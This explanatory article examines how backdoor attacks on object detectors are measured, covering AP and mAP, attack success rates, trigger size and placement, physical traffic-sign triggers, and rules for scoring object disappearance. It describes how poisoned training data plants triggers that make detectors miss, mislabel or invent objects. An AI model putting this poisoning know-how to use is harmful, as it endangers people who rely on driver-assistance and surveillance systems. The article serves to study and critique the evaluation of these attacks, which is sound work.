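# Measuring attack success and clean performance for backdoors in object detectors

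## How object detectors are scored and what a backdoor makes them do

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a rectangular box, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras depend on these models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally unless the image contains a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, which causes the model to make the error the attacker chose. Researchers measure such an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed.

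The attack success rate is easy to compute for an image classifier, which gives one label per image. A tester adds the trigger to 1,000 images, counts how many receive the attacker's label and divides by 1,000. A detector gives a list of objects whose length changes from image to image, so the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a street photograph shows four people, the tester puts a trigger on each, and the detector then misses three of them. The success rate is 75% if each person is one attempt. If the whole image is one attempt, the rate is 0% when all four people must vanish and 100% when one is enough.

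Researchers have chosen different units for counting attack success. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on object detectors, scores disappearances as a share of the number of objects. *DETOUR* (2026) counts at most one success per image, and only if the detector finds none of the objects that the attacker wanted gone. *CIS-BA* (2025) counts video frames.

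### From candidate boxes to a scored list

Two-stage and one-stage detectors both produce a large set of candidate boxes that a later step must filter, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object of any kind, then classifies each region and refines its box. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives 20,000 candidates as an example for Faster R-CNN's first stage. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts boxes and class scores directly across the whole image.

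Two operations shorten the detector's list of boxes. First, a confidence cut-off removes every box whose score is too low. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box still left until every box has been kept or deleted. Most detectors run NMS separately for each class, so a "person" box and a "car" box on the same object can both survive. This makes it harder to decide whether an attack has changed that object's class.

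Testers measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the two boxes share / area that they cover together

Suppose a true box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67. If the predicted box is 40 pixels off, the IoU falls to 6,000 / 14,000 = 0.43. Under the common requirement of an IoU of at least 0.5, the first prediction counts as correct and the second as wrong.

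The evaluator then matches predictions to true boxes. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, set out the rule for Pascal VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes that many backdoor papers still use. The evaluator takes predictions from most to least confident and assigns each one to a true object of the same class if their IoU exceeds 0.5. Each true object can be matched only once, so five boxes on one dog count as one correct detection and four false ones.

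A matched prediction is a true positive, an unmatched prediction is a false positive, and a true object left without a match is a false negative. Because matching happens within a class, a "car" box placed perfectly on a person is a false positive for "car". If no "person" box covers the same spot, there is also a false negative for "person".

Two fractions follow from these counts:

Precision = true positives / all predictions

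Recall = true positives / all true objects

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence cut-off. Lowering it keeps more boxes, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision can rise or fall. Average precision (AP) doesn't require choosing a single cut-off because it uses the whole ranking of detections by confidence.

### One average precision by hand

For example, a small test set contains four people, and the detector returns five boxes for the class "person". The boxes ranked second and fifth lie on empty background, and no box covers the fourth person.

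| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The raw curve zigzags, as the precision column shows, so evaluators first replace the precision at each recall level with the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. In this example, precision becomes 1.00 up to a recall of 0.25, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that because the detector never finds the fourth person.

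AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625

Pascal VOC has used this all-point method since 2010. Before that, it sampled the curve at 11 evenly spaced recall levels, which would give 0.614 here. COCO, a benchmark with 80 classes, samples the curve at 101 levels, which gives 0.629. The gaps are small in this example, but Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* that evaluation tools compute AP differently, so figures that look equivalent may not be.

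How much a false positive lowers AP depends heavily on its rank. Deleting the false box at rank 5 leaves AP at 0.625, while deleting the one at rank 2 raises it to 0.75. The result would be the same if the box at rank 2 were a second box on the first person, because a duplicate is also a false positive. AP can therefore fall while the detector still finds everyone it found before. This is one reason Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, object to reading a fall in AP as a count of vanished objects.

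### From one class to many

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. For mAP@50, a match needs an IoU of at least 0.5. For mAP@50:95, the evaluator repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. A copy of COCO's evaluation code on Hugging Face uses these ten thresholds and the 101 recall levels by default.

The two scales give very different scores for the five predictions above. Suppose the correct boxes at ranks 1, 3 and 4 have IoUs of 0.92, 0.78 and 0.57. At thresholds of 0.50 and 0.55, all three count and AP is 0.625. At the four thresholds from 0.60 to 0.75, the box at rank 4 becomes a false positive and AP drops to 0.417. From 0.80 to 0.90, only the first box counts and AP is 0.25. At 0.95, none do, so AP is 0. The average over the ten thresholds is 0.367.

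The same output therefore scores 0.625 on mAP@50 and 0.367 on mAP@50:95. As *DART* (2024) notes, mAP@50:95 can never be the higher of the two, because a stricter threshold only turns correct boxes into wrong ones. Among backdoor papers, Chan and colleagues and *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) report mAP@50, whereas *BadDet+* reports mAP@50:95.

Averaging over classes has a consequence that matters more for backdoors than the choice of scale. With K classes,

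mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + APₖ) / K

If one of a detector's K classes loses d points of AP and the others don't change, mAP falls by only d/K. A detector with 80 classes could lose 40 points of AP on "person" while its mAP falls by only half a point.

In one of their attacks, Chan and colleagues used a trigger that made the detector stop detecting people. They scored each backdoored detector on clean images and again on triggered images, using the true labels both times.

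| Detector and dataset | K | Person AP, clean to triggered | d | d/K | Measured fall in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 20 | 76.6 to 27.1 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 20 | 76.8 to 51.0 | 25.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 80 | 56.8 to 11.2 | 45.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 80 | 75.3 to 32.1 | 43.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The rule predicts the measured fall to within 0.3 points in every row. Rounding and slight changes in the other classes account for the difference. On COCO, Faster R-CNN lost four fifths of its person AP, but its mAP fell from 36.9 to 36.1, too little to worry anyone who saw only the average.

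The dilution disappears when an attack affects most classes at once. Another of their attacks made the detector label objects of every other class as "person", and the mAP of Faster R-CNN on COCO fell from 36.1 on clean images to 5.3 on triggered ones.

### What the attacker wants the detector to do

An attacker usually plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data. In *BadDet*, the attacker blends a small chessboard pattern, the trigger, into a fraction of the training images. This fraction is called the poisoning rate. The attacker then changes those images' labels to match the output the trigger should produce and publishes the dataset, and someone else trains a detector on it normally. *BadDet+* assumes a stronger attacker who also controls the training procedure.

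Chan and colleagues set out four versions of the attack, which later papers often group under three goals: disappearance, misclassification and generation.

In an object disappearance attack (ODA), a trigger makes the detector miss an object that is present. For example, a trigger beside a pedestrian makes a car's detector miss the pedestrian. To train the detector to do this, the attacker deletes the boxes of the chosen class from the labels of the poisoned images.

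A misclassification attack changes an object's predicted class but leaves its bounding box in place. The regional form (RMA) affects the object that carries the trigger. For example, a security system mistakes a marked car for a person with permission to enter. The global form (GMA) needs one trigger for the whole image. With a pattern in the top left corner of a motorway scene, the detector classifies every vehicle as a "person". To create the labels for this attack, the attacker keeps all the boxes and replaces their classes.

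An object generation attack (OGA) makes the detector report an object that isn't there. For example, the detector mistakes a patch on an empty road for a person, and a self-driving car brakes. To plant this backdoor, the attacker keeps the true labels and adds one box around the trigger.

The phrase "target class" means different things in these attacks, which often causes confusion. In a disappearance attack it is the class that should vanish, and in the others it is the class that should appear. Some later attacks have no target class, such as a version of *AnywhereDoor* (2024) that removes every object. Wang and colleagues describe scene-level attacks, in which a single trigger disturbs detections across the whole image and can cause all three kinds of error at once.

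The goals also require different changes to the detector's confidence scores. According to *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), a disappearance requires the scores of all classes to fall below the confidence cut-off, while a misclassification requires the score of a wrong class to rise above it. The original class can also stay above the cut-off in a misclassification, and since NMS usually treats each class separately, the detector may report both the car and the false person. Whether that counts as a success depends on the scoring rule.

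### The first success rates

The general form of ASR is successes divided by attempts. Chan and colleagues gave each attack its own version, with "person" as the target class throughout and a requirement of more than 0.5 for both confidence and IoU. These were their results, in per cent:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 98.1 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
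| Regional misclassification | 88.2 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
| Global misclassification | 61.5 | 47.4 | 75.7 | 48.5 |
| Disappearance | 67.3 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

The table is weak evidence for ranking the attacks by difficulty. The paper infers from the gap between generation and disappearance that a detector learns to recognise a trigger more easily than it learns to let a trigger cancel an object. That may well be true, but the two figures have different denominators: the number of triggers for generation, and the number of people in the clean test images for disappearance. The set-ups also differ. The generation attack poisoned 10% of the training images with a trigger 9 pixels wide, while the disappearance attack poisoned 20% with a trigger 29 pixels wide. On VOC, the two attacks also used different editions of the dataset.

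*BadDet* states in its text that the global attack has a lower success rate than the regional attack for the same detector and dataset, but its table lists 75.7 for both attacks on YOLOv3 with VOC. This may be a copying error, since the global figure is at least 10 points lower in the other three columns.

### The two claims of an attack paper

A paper that proposes a backdoor attack claims that the attack often succeeds when the trigger is present and that the detector behaves much as it should when the trigger is absent. The second claim makes the attack a backdoor, because a buyer who tests the detector on ordinary images must find nothing wrong with it. *AnywhereDoor* aims for a high attack success rate (ASR) on triggered images without reducing mAP@50:95 on clean ones.

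Attack success and clean mAP need to be read together, because a detector with no backdoor can score well on either one. A broken detector that never returns a box has a disappearance rate of 100% and an mAP of zero, while a normally trained detector passes the clean test without having a backdoor.

The first of these cases may have occurred in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), which studies detectors that find whatever classes a user names in text. In one set of its disappearance experiments, every method reached an ASR of 100%, in many cases possibly because the detector suppressed the class indiscriminately. The paper therefore counts a disappearance attack as successful only if the trigger at least halves the AP of the attacked class and the AP on clean images is higher than before the model was tuned.

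Few papers define the second claim so precisely, and there is no agreed threshold for "little change". In the results of *AnywhereDoor*, clean mAP falls by 1.2 to 3.2 points. The 3.2-point loss is about an eighth of that detector's starting mAP of 25.2, while a 2.9-point loss from 63.9 is less than a twentieth.

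## Building the test images that carry the trigger

To test whether an attack works, researchers edit the trigger into ordinary test images. They have to decide which objects get a trigger, its size and position, whether every object in an image gets one at the same time, and which labels to compare the detector's output with. These decisions don't change the backdoored detector, but each can change the reported success rate, sometimes by tens of percentage points.

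### Which objects receive a trigger

In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues put a trigger on every object outside the target class for the regional misclassification attack. For the disappearance attack, they put one on every object in the target class. For the generation attack, they put the trigger at a random point in the image.

Dunnett and colleagues are more selective in *BadDet+*. They scale the trigger to 10% of the object's shortest side. If the result is under 4 pixels, they discard the trigger and the object drops out of the test. If it is over 24 pixels, they cut it to 24. The lower limit implies a minimum object size:

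0.10 × shortest side ≥ 4 pixels, so shortest side ≥ 40 pixels

Requiring a box's shortest side to be at least 32 pixels removes the objects that COCO calls small, which have an area under 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. A box with an area below 1,024 pixels must have at least one side shorter than 32. The rule also removes some larger, narrow objects. For example, a skateboard 200 pixels long and 30 high is excluded even though it covers 6,000 pixels.

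The comparison holds only if both limits refer to the same image resolution. If a tester enlarges the image by half before adding triggers, the skateboard becomes 45 pixels high and qualifies. The comparison also treats an object's area as the area of its box. COCO measures area by counting the pixels inside the object's outline, so a thin object lying diagonally across a large box can be "small" and still qualify.

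Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, set a stricter rule for their disappearance attack, which later papers call Align. An object must be at least five times as tall and five times as wide as the trigger, and the detector must find it correctly without the trigger. The trigger then covers at most 4% of the object's box, so the object is unlikely to vanish merely because the trigger blocks part of it. Cheng and colleagues checked this by running clean detectors on the same triggered images, and only 1.6% to 6.6% of the objects vanished. Chan and colleagues ran a similar control for their disappearance trigger and found that less than 5% of objects vanished.

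The three rules admit very different objects:

| Test | Trigger side | Smallest eligible object |
|---|---|---|
| *BadDet*, disappearance | 29 pixels | no minimum stated |
| *BadDet+* | 4 to 24 pixels | 40 pixels on the shortest side |
| Align, 10-pixel trigger | 10 pixels | 50 pixels on both sides |
| Align, 30-pixel trigger | 30 pixels | 150 pixels on both sides |

Align reports disappearance rates above 90% for triggers of 10, 20 and 30 pixels. These rates are weak evidence that trigger size hardly matters because, as the last two rows show, the larger trigger is tested on a different set of objects, with everything between 50 and 150 pixels excluded. Cheng and colleagues' generation attack puts the trigger on empty background, so it doesn't require objects of a minimum size. Its success rate falls from 99.1% with a 30-pixel trigger to 86.0% with a 10-pixel one.

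Excluding objects below a minimum size can raise the success rate considerably. Suppose a test set has 100 objects, 40 of them below the minimum, and an attack changes the class of 30% of the small objects and 90% of the others. The success rate is (12 + 54) / 100 = 66% over all objects, but 90% if the small ones are excluded.

Chan and colleagues found that regional misclassification did worse on COCO than on VOC. They attribute this to COCO's small objects, many of which the detector missed even with the trigger on them. But their disappearance attack did better on COCO, so removing small objects won't necessarily raise the success rate of every attack.

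### How large the trigger is

A trigger can have a fixed size in pixels or grow with the object. Chan and colleagues list fixed sizes, from 9 pixels for generation to 49 for global misclassification. *BadDet+* says the *BadDet* triggers scale with the object, which doesn't match those figures. The 29-pixel trigger for regional misclassification and disappearance would cover 82% of a 32-by-32-pixel object but 2% of a 200-by-200-pixel one. Under the 10% rule, the trigger covers 1% of any square object between 40 and 240 pixels wide, and less of anything larger.

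Scaling the trigger with the object is closer to what a camera would see. As a car moves away from a road sign, a sticker on the sign and the sign itself shrink together in the image, whereas a fixed-size trigger would cover more and more of the sign.

Dunnett and colleagues tested how much this matters for Align. The attack scatters triggers of one size over the backgrounds of training images and leaves the labels alone, so that the detector learns to treat anything with a trigger on it as background. They trained detectors on COCO in this way and measured disappearance twice, first with triggers of the training size and then with triggers scaled to each object. They also trained a variant, Align Random, on background triggers of random sizes. The success rates, in per cent, were:

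| Detector | Align, fixed | Align, scaled | Align Random, fixed | Align Random, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.81 | 38.23 | 61.63 | 61.93 |
| FCOS | 55.98 | 33.35 | 53.05 | 55.23 |
| DINO | 50.66 | 32.15 | 78.23 | 79.92 |

Align lost more than a third of its successes on every detector when the test triggers changed size. Align Random's success rate hardly changed, which is good evidence that the loss came from the mismatch between training and test sizes rather than from scaled triggers being harder in general.

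On DINO, the variant also raised the fixed-size result by almost 28 points, but it lowered mAP on clean images to 38.5, compared with 44.1 for ordinary Align and 50.4 for a detector without a backdoor.

Even the fixed-size figure for Faster R-CNN is well below the 77.0% that Cheng and colleagues reported. The re-test used a blue square as the trigger, while the original test used a patch of random noise, and the two tests had different rules for which objects count. Trigger size therefore explains only part of the gap between 77.0% and 38.23%.

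*DETOUR* reports a similar sensitivity for DETR, a transformer-based detector. The detector learned a 50-pixel trigger in the top left corner, and the test images carried that trigger in the same place at different sizes. When the trigger's pixels replaced those of the image, success was 87% at 50 pixels, about 70% at 100 and below 10% at 10. When the trigger's pixel values were instead added to the image, success was 76% at 50 pixels, about 30% at 100 and about 20% at 10. The effect of resizing the trigger therefore depends on how the tester inserts it.

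### Where the trigger sits

Chan and colleagues normally put the trigger in the top left corner of each object's box, or of the whole image for the global attack. They repeated the experiment with random positions, using Faster R-CNN on VOC. Attack success rose by 0.1 points for regional misclassification and 0.5 for disappearance, and fell by 2.6 for global misclassification. They concluded that the trigger's location does not influence the results.

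That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because the trigger positions were random in both the training and test images, so the detector had learned to respond to a trigger anywhere. The experiment did not test what happens when the trigger appears in one place during training and in another during testing.

*DETOUR* tests exactly this case. A DETR model learned a global misclassification attack on VOC 2012 images of 640 by 640 pixels, always with the trigger in the top left corner. The test moved the trigger across the image in steps of 50 pixels, giving 12 × 12 = 144 positions, and averaged the success rates:

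Average success = (ASR at position 1 + … + ASR at position 144) / 144

The average attack success rate across the 144 positions was between 3.6% and 4.4% for triggers of 10 to 40 pixels. An attack that always worked at six positions and never at the other 138 would average about 4%. The attack succeeded more often near the training position. In a finer scan of the 80-by-80-pixel region in the corner containing that position, the average ranged from 12.8% for the smallest trigger to 51.3% for the largest.

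The gap was just as wide on COCO. A trigger learned in the corner had a success rate of 85.23% there and 4.45% on average across the image. For the other five attack goals in the paper, success was 85% to 100% in the corner and 7% to 58% on average. A paper that tests only the training position would report the corner figures without showing how much lower the averages are.

Training at more positions largely removes the problem. Alternating between two positions raised the average from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on which two. The full DETOUR attack varies the trigger's position, size and viewing angle during training, and its global misclassification rate on COCO was 84.72% with the trigger in the corner and 82.60% on average.

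The two papers' results are therefore compatible. They also involve different kinds of movement of the trigger. A trigger in the corner of an object's box already appears all over the image, because the objects do, and only its position within the box is fixed. *DETOUR* fixed the trigger's position in the image itself, which trains the detector on a much narrower range of positions.

A high average success rate across positions can also mean that the detector mislabels objects even without the trigger. When *DETOUR* used a very faint trigger, the attack seemed to work almost anywhere, but the detector's labelling accuracy on clean images was only 40% to 60%, compared with over 90% for a clean detector. The model couldn't detect the trigger reliably and had learned to label many ordinary objects as "person".

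### From edited images to physical signs

Dunnett and colleagues examined trigger position on traffic signs, using the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD). They trained separate detectors with a blue square high on the sign, low on the sign or in both places. They tested each detector on the arrangement it was trained with and averaged the three results to get the "fixed" result. For "random", they placed the square anywhere in the sign's box in both training and testing. They then replaced the edited triggers with real ones.

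The physical test used the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), which comes from earlier work on the Morph attack and contains signs with real triggers on them. PTSD has no random placements, so the "random" label for this test means that the detector was trained on random positions and then tested on the high, low and double arrangements.

These are the success rates of the BadDet+ disappearance attack, in per cent:

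| Detector | MTSD, fixed | MTSD, random | PTSD, fixed training | PTSD, random training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.77 | 83.68 | 59.59 | 62.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.90 | 89.38 | 61.95 | 63.20 |
| DINO | 97.75 | 92.31 | 85.16 | 76.75 |
| YOLOv5 | 92.95 | 87.08 | 65.56 | 68.80 |

Random placement lowered success on the edited images by 5 to 10 points, even though placement was also random during training. That is more than Chan and colleagues saw, and success fell far more for some older attacks. The success rate of UBA, which aims to make objects of any class disappear, fell from 65.32% to 22.63% on YOLOv5.

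Attack success dropped more when testing moved to physical signs than when the trigger's position varied. With fixed trigger positions, it fell by 34 points on FCOS, from 93.77% to 59.59%, and only DINO's drop was smaller than 25 points. *BadDet+* presents its attack as physically robust, and it did beat the other disappearance attacks compared on PTSD, but FCOS still detected about two in five of the physical signs that should have vanished from its output.

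Random training gave the lower figure on edited images for all four detectors, but the higher figure on physical signs for three of them. A researcher who compared the two kinds of training only on edited images would have picked the worse one for those three. The differences are only 1 to 3 points, so this result is only suggestive.

Misclassification rates fell less on three of the four detectors when testing moved from MTSD to the photographs. For FCOS with fixed positions, the BadDet+ rate fell from 96.41% to 85.16%. These drops can't be attributed to the real trigger alone, because the photographs also differ from MTSD in their signs, scenes and cameras.

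### One object at a time or all at once

Chan and colleagues put triggers on all eligible objects in an image and run the detector once. Dunnett and colleagues make a separate copy of the image for each eligible object, with a trigger on that object only, so a photograph with 12 eligible signs becomes 12 test images. Both methods can have the same denominator, the number of triggered objects, but they can give different rates because objects in one image affect each other.

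When boxes overlap, a trigger placed for one object can also fall inside another object's box. Suppose two people stand close together, and the first person's box runs from 0 to 100 pixels across the image while the second person's runs from 60 to 160, at the same height. Each person gets a 20-pixel trigger in the top left corner of their box. The second person's trigger covers pixels 60 to 80, so it also lies inside the first person's box. The first person's trigger covers pixels 0 to 20 and lies only inside their own box.

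Now suppose that any trigger inside a box makes the person vanish with a probability of 0.6, independently of other triggers. Testing one person at a time gives an expected rate of 60%. With both triggers present, the first person has two chances to vanish:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

The expected rate for the pair is then (0.84 + 0.60) / 2 = 72%. Real triggers won't act independently, but the extra trigger could plausibly raise the rate in crowded scenes. It also hides a little more of the first person, which makes detection harder even without a backdoor.

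*Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* describes the same conflict during training. Its trigger is a faint pattern that fills an object's whole box, so any overlapping box contains part of it. If the attacker deletes only the triggered object's label, the detector learns to ignore one object and report its neighbour, although both contain the pattern. To avoid this, the attacker also triggers every box that overlaps the first, every box that overlaps those, and so on. A detector trained this way learns to miss whole clusters of overlapping objects, so testing one object at a time would create a situation that the attacker deliberately avoided in training.

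Training can create the opposite mismatch, in which a test image has more triggers than any image the detector was trained on. In the *BadDet+* experiments, each poisoned training image for that attack has exactly one triggered object, which matches the one-at-a-time test but not a test image with many triggers. The original *BadDet* attacks train on images in which several objects can carry triggers.

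For misclassification attacks, putting a trigger on every object can also lower the measured success rate because of NMS. For example, a cat might fill most of an armchair, so that their boxes have an IoU of 0.6, and the attack might turn any triggered object into a "person". If only one of them carries a trigger, the detector returns a "person" box and a box of another class, and NMS within each class keeps both. If both carry triggers, the detector produces two heavily overlapping "person" boxes, and NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the higher-scoring one. The attack has changed the detector's label for both objects, but a rule that requires a separate box for each counts only one success.

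Testing one object at a time shows more clearly how a trigger affects the object that carries it. Testing all objects at once takes less computation and would represent an attacker who can mark everything in a scene. *BadDet+* doesn't report success rates for both procedures on the same detector, so its results can't show how much the rates differ in practice.

### Which labels to score against

To compute AP on the triggered images, a tester needs labels to compare the detector's output against. Chan and colleagues use two sets of labels for the same images. Their "attacked dataset" uses the attacker's labels, which describe what the backdoor should make the detector report, while their "attacked + benign dataset" uses the original labels, which describe what is really there. A successful attack should usually produce a high AP on the first dataset and a low AP on the second.

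Take an image with one person and two cars, and a global attack that should turn everything into a "person". The original labels are one person and two cars. The attacker's labels are three people, in the same boxes. Suppose the detector places every box perfectly:

| Detector's output | Person AP, attacker's labels | Person AP, original labels | mAP, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, two cars (attack fails) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
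| Three people (attack succeeds) | 1.00 | 0.33 to 1.00 | 0.17 to 0.50 |

The second row gives ranges because AP depends on how the boxes rank by confidence. Against the original labels, two of the three "person" boxes are false positives. If the box on the real person has the highest score, the false boxes rank below it and person AP stays at 1.00. If it has the lowest score, person AP falls to 0.33. Car AP is zero either way because the detector reports no cars, so mAP shows the damage more reliably than person AP does.

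The results for Faster R-CNN on VOC show how much the choice of labels matters:

| Attack | Person AP, attacker's labels | Person AP, original labels | mAP, attacker's labels | mAP, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional misclassification | 80.3 | 28.0 | 80.3 | 29.1 |
| Global misclassification | 59.6 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 57.3 |
| Disappearance | undefined | 27.1 | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| Generation | 89.1 | not reported | 69.4 | not reported |

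For the two misclassification attacks, mAP and person AP are identical under the attacker's labels because those labels contain only the class "person". As expected, the regional attack's scores on the two label sets differ by over 50 points. The global attack scores almost the same on both, which fits its lower success rate. Many objects kept their original class, so the output partly agrees with each label set.

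The attacker's labels for a disappearance attack contain no people, so person AP is undefined. The mAP over the remaining classes is little help in measuring the attack, since a detector that ignored the trigger would find the same cats, cars and chairs. The original labels are needed to count the people the detector misses.

In the generation attack, the attacker adds a "person" box of 30 by 60 pixels around each trigger. Person AP on the attacker's labels was 89.1, compared with 76.1 for the same detector on clean images. The score was higher because every test image had gained one extra "person", which the backdoor made easy to detect, with an average confidence above 0.95. AP on the attacker's labels therefore mixes the attack's success with the detector's ordinary performance, in proportions that depend on how many real people the test images contain.

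## Scoring attacks that make objects disappear

Testers can score a disappearance attack by checking whether the detector still returns a box for each triggered object. Some papers instead take a low mAP on triggered images as evidence that objects have vanished. This can be misleading because mAP can collapse even when the detector still finds every object, and it can barely change when most of the people in the test set go undetected.

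### The rule step by step

For each triggered object, the tester takes four steps:

1. Run the detector on the triggered image and keep the boxes that survive the confidence cut-off and NMS.
2. Calculate the IoU between each of these boxes and the object's true box.
3. Discard every box whose IoU is below the threshold, usually 0.5.
4. Count a success if no box remains, and a failure otherwise.

Disappearance rate = triggered objects with no remaining box / all triggered objects

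Suppose the detector returns three boxes around a triggered person, and both the confidence cut-off and the IoU threshold are 0.5:

| Predicted class | Confidence | IoU with the person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.31 | 0.88 | discarded, score too low |
| person | 0.84 | 0.35 | discarded, overlap too small |
| dog | 0.72 | 0.79 | remains |

Under these four steps, the attack counts as a failure because the "dog" box remains. But a tester who accepts only boxes of the object's original class would discard that box too and count the person as vanished.

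### Any class or only the original one

A class-specific rule counts an object as vanished when no box of its original class remains, while a class-blind rule also requires that no box of any other class remains. Suppose a test has 100 triggered people. The detector still reports 55 of them as people, gives 25 only a box of another class, and gives 20 no box at all. The disappearance rate is 45% under the class-specific rule and 20% under the class-blind one. The class-specific rate is always at least as high as the class-blind rate.

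The gap can be far larger. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues use the class-specific rule for disappearance. They also trained detectors to misclassify triggered objects, and for those they reported how often the detector still found the original class and how often it found the attacker's class. From these two figures one can work out how the misclassification attack would score if a tester treated it as a disappearance attack. The rates on COCO, in per cent, are:

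| Detector | Disappearance attack, class-specific | Misclassification attack, class-specific | Misclassification attack, class-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 96.95 | 97.22 | at most 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.46 | 96.82 | at most 0.55 |
| DINO | 97.60 | 98.46 | at most 2.73 |

Under the misclassification attack, FCOS still predicted the original class for 2.78% of triggered objects, so 97.22% "vanished" in the class-specific sense. But it predicted the attacker's class for 99.28% of triggered objects, so at most 0.72% had no box at all. By the class-specific measure, the misclassification attack would get a higher disappearance rate than the real disappearance attack on two of the three detectors, even though it makes almost nothing disappear.

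The BadDet+ disappearance attack adds a training penalty that lowers the score of the object's original class, and the ordinary training loss is supposed to push the object towards "background" rather than another class. Some objects could still end up in another class, and the class-specific rate would count them as successes. The same team's paper on adversarial fine-tuning describes a disappearance as a fall in the scores of all classes, which is closer to the class-blind rule.

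Among the papers with a class-blind rule is one on thermal cameras. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, used a heated sign as a trigger to make cars vanish or turn into "persons". The published rules compare as follows:

| Paper | When a disappearance counts |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | the box of the attacked class vanishes or its confidence drops below 0.5 |
| Dunnett and colleagues | no box of the original class remains |
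| Yin and colleagues | no box of any class remains |
| *DETOUR* | no box of any class remains on any attacked object in the image |
| Cheng and colleagues | the box has "disappeared", with no condition on class stated |

Yin and colleagues' rule separates their two attack goals. A car that the detector relabels as a "person" counts as a successful misclassification but a failed disappearance. Under a class-specific rule, it would count as a success for both goals.

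Cheng and colleagues add the trigger and check whether the detector fails to detect the object's existence, which suggests that their rule ignores the predicted class. Dunnett and colleagues cite this test as the model for their own, but their rule takes class into account. The two rules may give similar results for Align, because that attack teaches the detector to treat the trigger as background rather than as a sign of another class.

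Defining the attack in words may not settle the question either. Zeng and colleagues define disappearance as a failure to generate an object's prediction, meaning its box and label together. Read literally, this definition could include an object that keeps its box but gets a new label, although they list misclassification as a separate attack.

Whether an object detected as the wrong class should count as having disappeared depends on what the detector is for. A car that brakes for dogs as well as people will still brake for a pedestrian labelled "dog", but a camera that counts people will leave that pedestrian out. A paper can cover both uses by reporting three shares: objects with a box of the original class, objects with only a box of another class, and objects with no box.

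### When a neighbour's box hides a success

The class-blind rule can also undercount real disappearances. Suppose a motorcyclist rides towards the camera. The rider's box is 100 pixels wide and runs from row 0 to row 160, while the motorbike's box has the same width and runs from row 50 to row 200. The boxes share 11,000 square pixels and together cover 20,000, so their IoU is 0.55. If an attack removes only the rider, the motorbike's box still overlaps the rider's enough to count as a detection of the rider. *DETOUR* counts the whole image as a failure if one object remains, so this image would fail even if everyone else in it had disappeared.

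A class-specific rule avoids this error for a rider and a motorbike but not for two people. If two people's boxes are the same size, 100 pixels wide, and one is 25 pixels to the right of the other, their IoU is 75 / 125 = 0.6. The box of the person who remains then also counts as a detection of the person who vanished.

Matching each box to at most one object, as evaluators do for AP, would prevent both errors. The detector's only box would go to the object it fits best, leaving the vanished object without a match. The formula in *DETOUR* instead takes the highest IoU between an object and any predicted box, so one box can count for several objects.

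### A low mAP with nothing missing

*Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced UBA, an attack meant to make objects of any class vanish, and used mAP to measure disappearance. Each object in the COCO test images had a white patch at its centre, a tenth of the width and height of the object's box. On these images, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 10.6 with the backdoor and 35.2 without it, Sparse R-CNN had 7.7 and 35.7, and TOOD had 13.5 and 39.2.

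The ordinary detectors' scores show that the patches alone did little harm. In the paper's example images, some objects lost their boxes. But mAP can't measure how many did, because it also falls when a detector adds false boxes or places boxes inaccurately.

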